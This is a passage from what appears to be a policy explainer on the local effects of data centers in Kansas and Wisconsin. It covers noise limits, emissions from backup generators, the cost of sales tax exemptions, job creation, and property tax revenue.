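In the open, sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cooling unit that makes 75 decibels at 50 feet would make about 57 at 400 feet. But ten identical units running together are 10 decibels louder than one, and a hundred are 20 decibels louder, so a tight group of a hundred would make about 77 decibels at 400 feet, before counting walls or other barriers. A real campus spreads its equipment out, so a reliable estimate requires a model of the specific site, not just an equipment rating from a brochure.

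Local noise limits are typically 50 to 60 decibels, according to the guide. The 75-decibel limit in Leavenworth County's June draft would be loose by that standard. Counties also have to choose where to measure. A limit at the property line protects neighboring land even if it is empty, while a limit at the nearest house allows more noise on land that somebody may want to build on later.

Low-frequency hum is harder to regulate. Most ordinances use a decibel scale that gives less weight to low pitches because people hear them less well. The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites a conservation group's warning that the hum is hard to capture with a decibel meter, so a data center could meet its noise limit and still keep people awake. Even the Commerce Department concedes that noise is a real concern and that most ordinances predate this kind of constant industrial noise.

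Data center noise can be reduced with practical measures. Fairfax County, Virginia, requires a 200-foot setback from homes, barriers around outdoor equipment, and noise studies before and after construction. The second study tests the developer's model against the finished building. Sound walls 30 feet or higher can reduce noise at nearby houses by 11 decibels.

### Backup generators

Data centers keep diesel generators for power outages and have to test them regularly. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine soot that can damage the lungs and heart. Federal rules have long let emergency generators run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and without limit in an emergency. The rules also set looser emissions standards for emergency engines than for engines that run routinely. For large generators, the Tier 4 Final standard in Leavenworth County's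 June draft cuts the nitrogen oxide limit by about 90%.

Monthly tests would run each of DAMAC's 60 generators in Edgerton for up to six hours a year, or up to 360 generator-hours in total. A single day-long outage with all 60 running would add 1,440 generator-hours, four times as much. The developers' usual reply that generators rarely run is fair for an ordinary year, but it doesn't address air quality during such an outage.

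Generators could also run when the grid is short of power. Evergy's large-load rates include an option that pays customers to cut their use or run their own generation when the utility needs help. Evergy says it is on heightened alert fewer than 10 days a year. On one of those days, a data center might switch from the grid to its diesel generators, often in hot weather, when smog is already worst. A county can ask the developer whether its generators will take part and write the answer into the permit.

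A power plant on the site, like the one in Bluestem's plans, is a much larger concern because it could run nearly all year if it burns gas to supply the data center. The Kansas Department of Health and Environment handles air quality in both cases.

### What the tax exemptions cost

A data center qualifies for SB 98's 20-year sales tax exemption only if its equipment includes systems that conserve and reuse water. The Commerce Department and the Kansas Intelligence Fusion Center, a state security office, also review the project before the company gets the exemption.

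The exemption is worth the most on servers. At the state's 6.5% rate, a buyer saves $65 million on every $1 billion of purchases, plus local tax. Operators replace their servers every three to five years, according to Guo and Seshadri, so a data center could buy four to seven sets during the 20-year exemption without paying sales tax. An estimate that counts only the original construction would leave out most of these savings.

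Wisconsin lawmakers passed a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2023. In a memo of March 18, 2026, the Legislative Fiscal Bureau, the legislature's nonpartisan budget office, estimated that the exemption would cost the state $1.5 billion while four projects were under construction and $369 million a year once they were running. The four are the campuses in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam, and a much smaller project by Epic in Verona, in Dane County.

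These sums are uncollected taxes over several years. A candidate for governor described them as more than $2 billion in public spending "this year." Wisconsin Watch's *Is Wisconsin state government spending $2 billion on data centers?* (2026) found that claim false.

How much revenue Wisconsin loses to its exemption depends on whether the companies would have come without it. Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Watch (2026) that the state could not realistically have captured this revenue, since the data centers would probably have gone elsewhere. Guo and Seshadri are more skeptical, citing research that incentives decide only a minority of location choices and arguing that power is now scarcer than tax breaks. If the exemption attracted a quarter of the investment, the state would be giving up about $277 million a year on projects it would have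 had anyway. Nobody has shown the true share. With 38 states offering incentives, a state that drops its exemption alone takes a bigger risk than one that acts with its neighbors.

Tricia Braun of the industry's Wisconsin Data Center Coalition objected that the estimate leaves out taxes paid by suppliers. That is true, and construction workers pay income tax as well. But the state would collect taxes from whatever work those people and companies did instead.

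Some defenders say the exemption is not a subsidy because a good sales tax should not fall on what businesses buy to make their products. The Badger Institute, a Wisconsin advocacy group, argues this in *Sales tax exemption isn’t a subsidy but a common shield*. Guo and Seshadri accept the principle but note that Wisconsin applies it only to data centers that make a large investment and obtain state certification, so a small firm that buys ten servers still pays the tax.

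### Jobs and property tax

Data centers provide the most work during construction. Port Washington expects 5,000 construction workers in 2027, and Microsoft had more than 3,000 at the peak of its first phase in Mount Pleasant. Guo and Seshadri found that construction employment in Racine County, which includes Mount Pleasant, rose 17.4% in two years, compared with 7.1% statewide. Total employment in the county fell slightly over the same period.

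That result is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's claim, taken from the real estate company CBRE, that each data center job creates 7.4 others. One county can't disprove a national average, and Racine might have lost more jobs without Microsoft. But the 7.4 figure is not a sound basis for forecasting jobs in a single county.

Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money invested. Guo and Seshadri cite a projection of 1,143 data center jobs in all of Wisconsin by 2029, up from 360 in 2024. Even if all of them depended on the sales tax exemption, its $369 million a year would come to about $323,000 per job. In Washington State, legislative auditors estimated that data centers in three urban counties had saved $42.4 million in tax since 2023, or $800,000 for each of the 53 family-wage jobs they reported adding (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas (2026), in *2026 tax preference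 review*). The jobs do pay well, and many do not require a four-year degree.

Property tax is the developers' better argument, but the amount depends on what a state taxes. The Kansas Department of Commerce points to Loudoun County, Virginia, which collected about $663 million from data centers in 2022, but Virginia lets its counties tax the computers inside. According to *Wisconsin's Tax Reform* (Redfern, 2025), Wisconsin has abolished most taxes on business equipment. Kansas has exempted most newly bought commercial machinery since 2006. In both states, the tax falls mainly on land and buildings, a small part of a data center's cost. The revenue can still be large for a village. Microsoft could eventually bring Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, more than $76 million a year, although much of it will first repay the debt from preparing the site.

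De Soto, Kansas, expects to collect money from a data center campus even while it waives the property tax. It granted Beale Infrastructure abatements of up to 10 years per building on the $3 billion campus, whose first phase will have 50 permanent jobs. The company will make smaller payments in place of the tax. The city also expects $5.5 million a year from a fee on the campus's electricity use, nearly three times the $1.9 million it now collects in property tax, Heimsoth reported. The city manager thought it would take five or six years, or longer, to reach that amount. Cities, not counties, usually charge such fees, so Leavenworth County cannot count on the same income from Bluestem, whose site lies outside any city. Property tax and any payments the county negotiates itself matter more to it.
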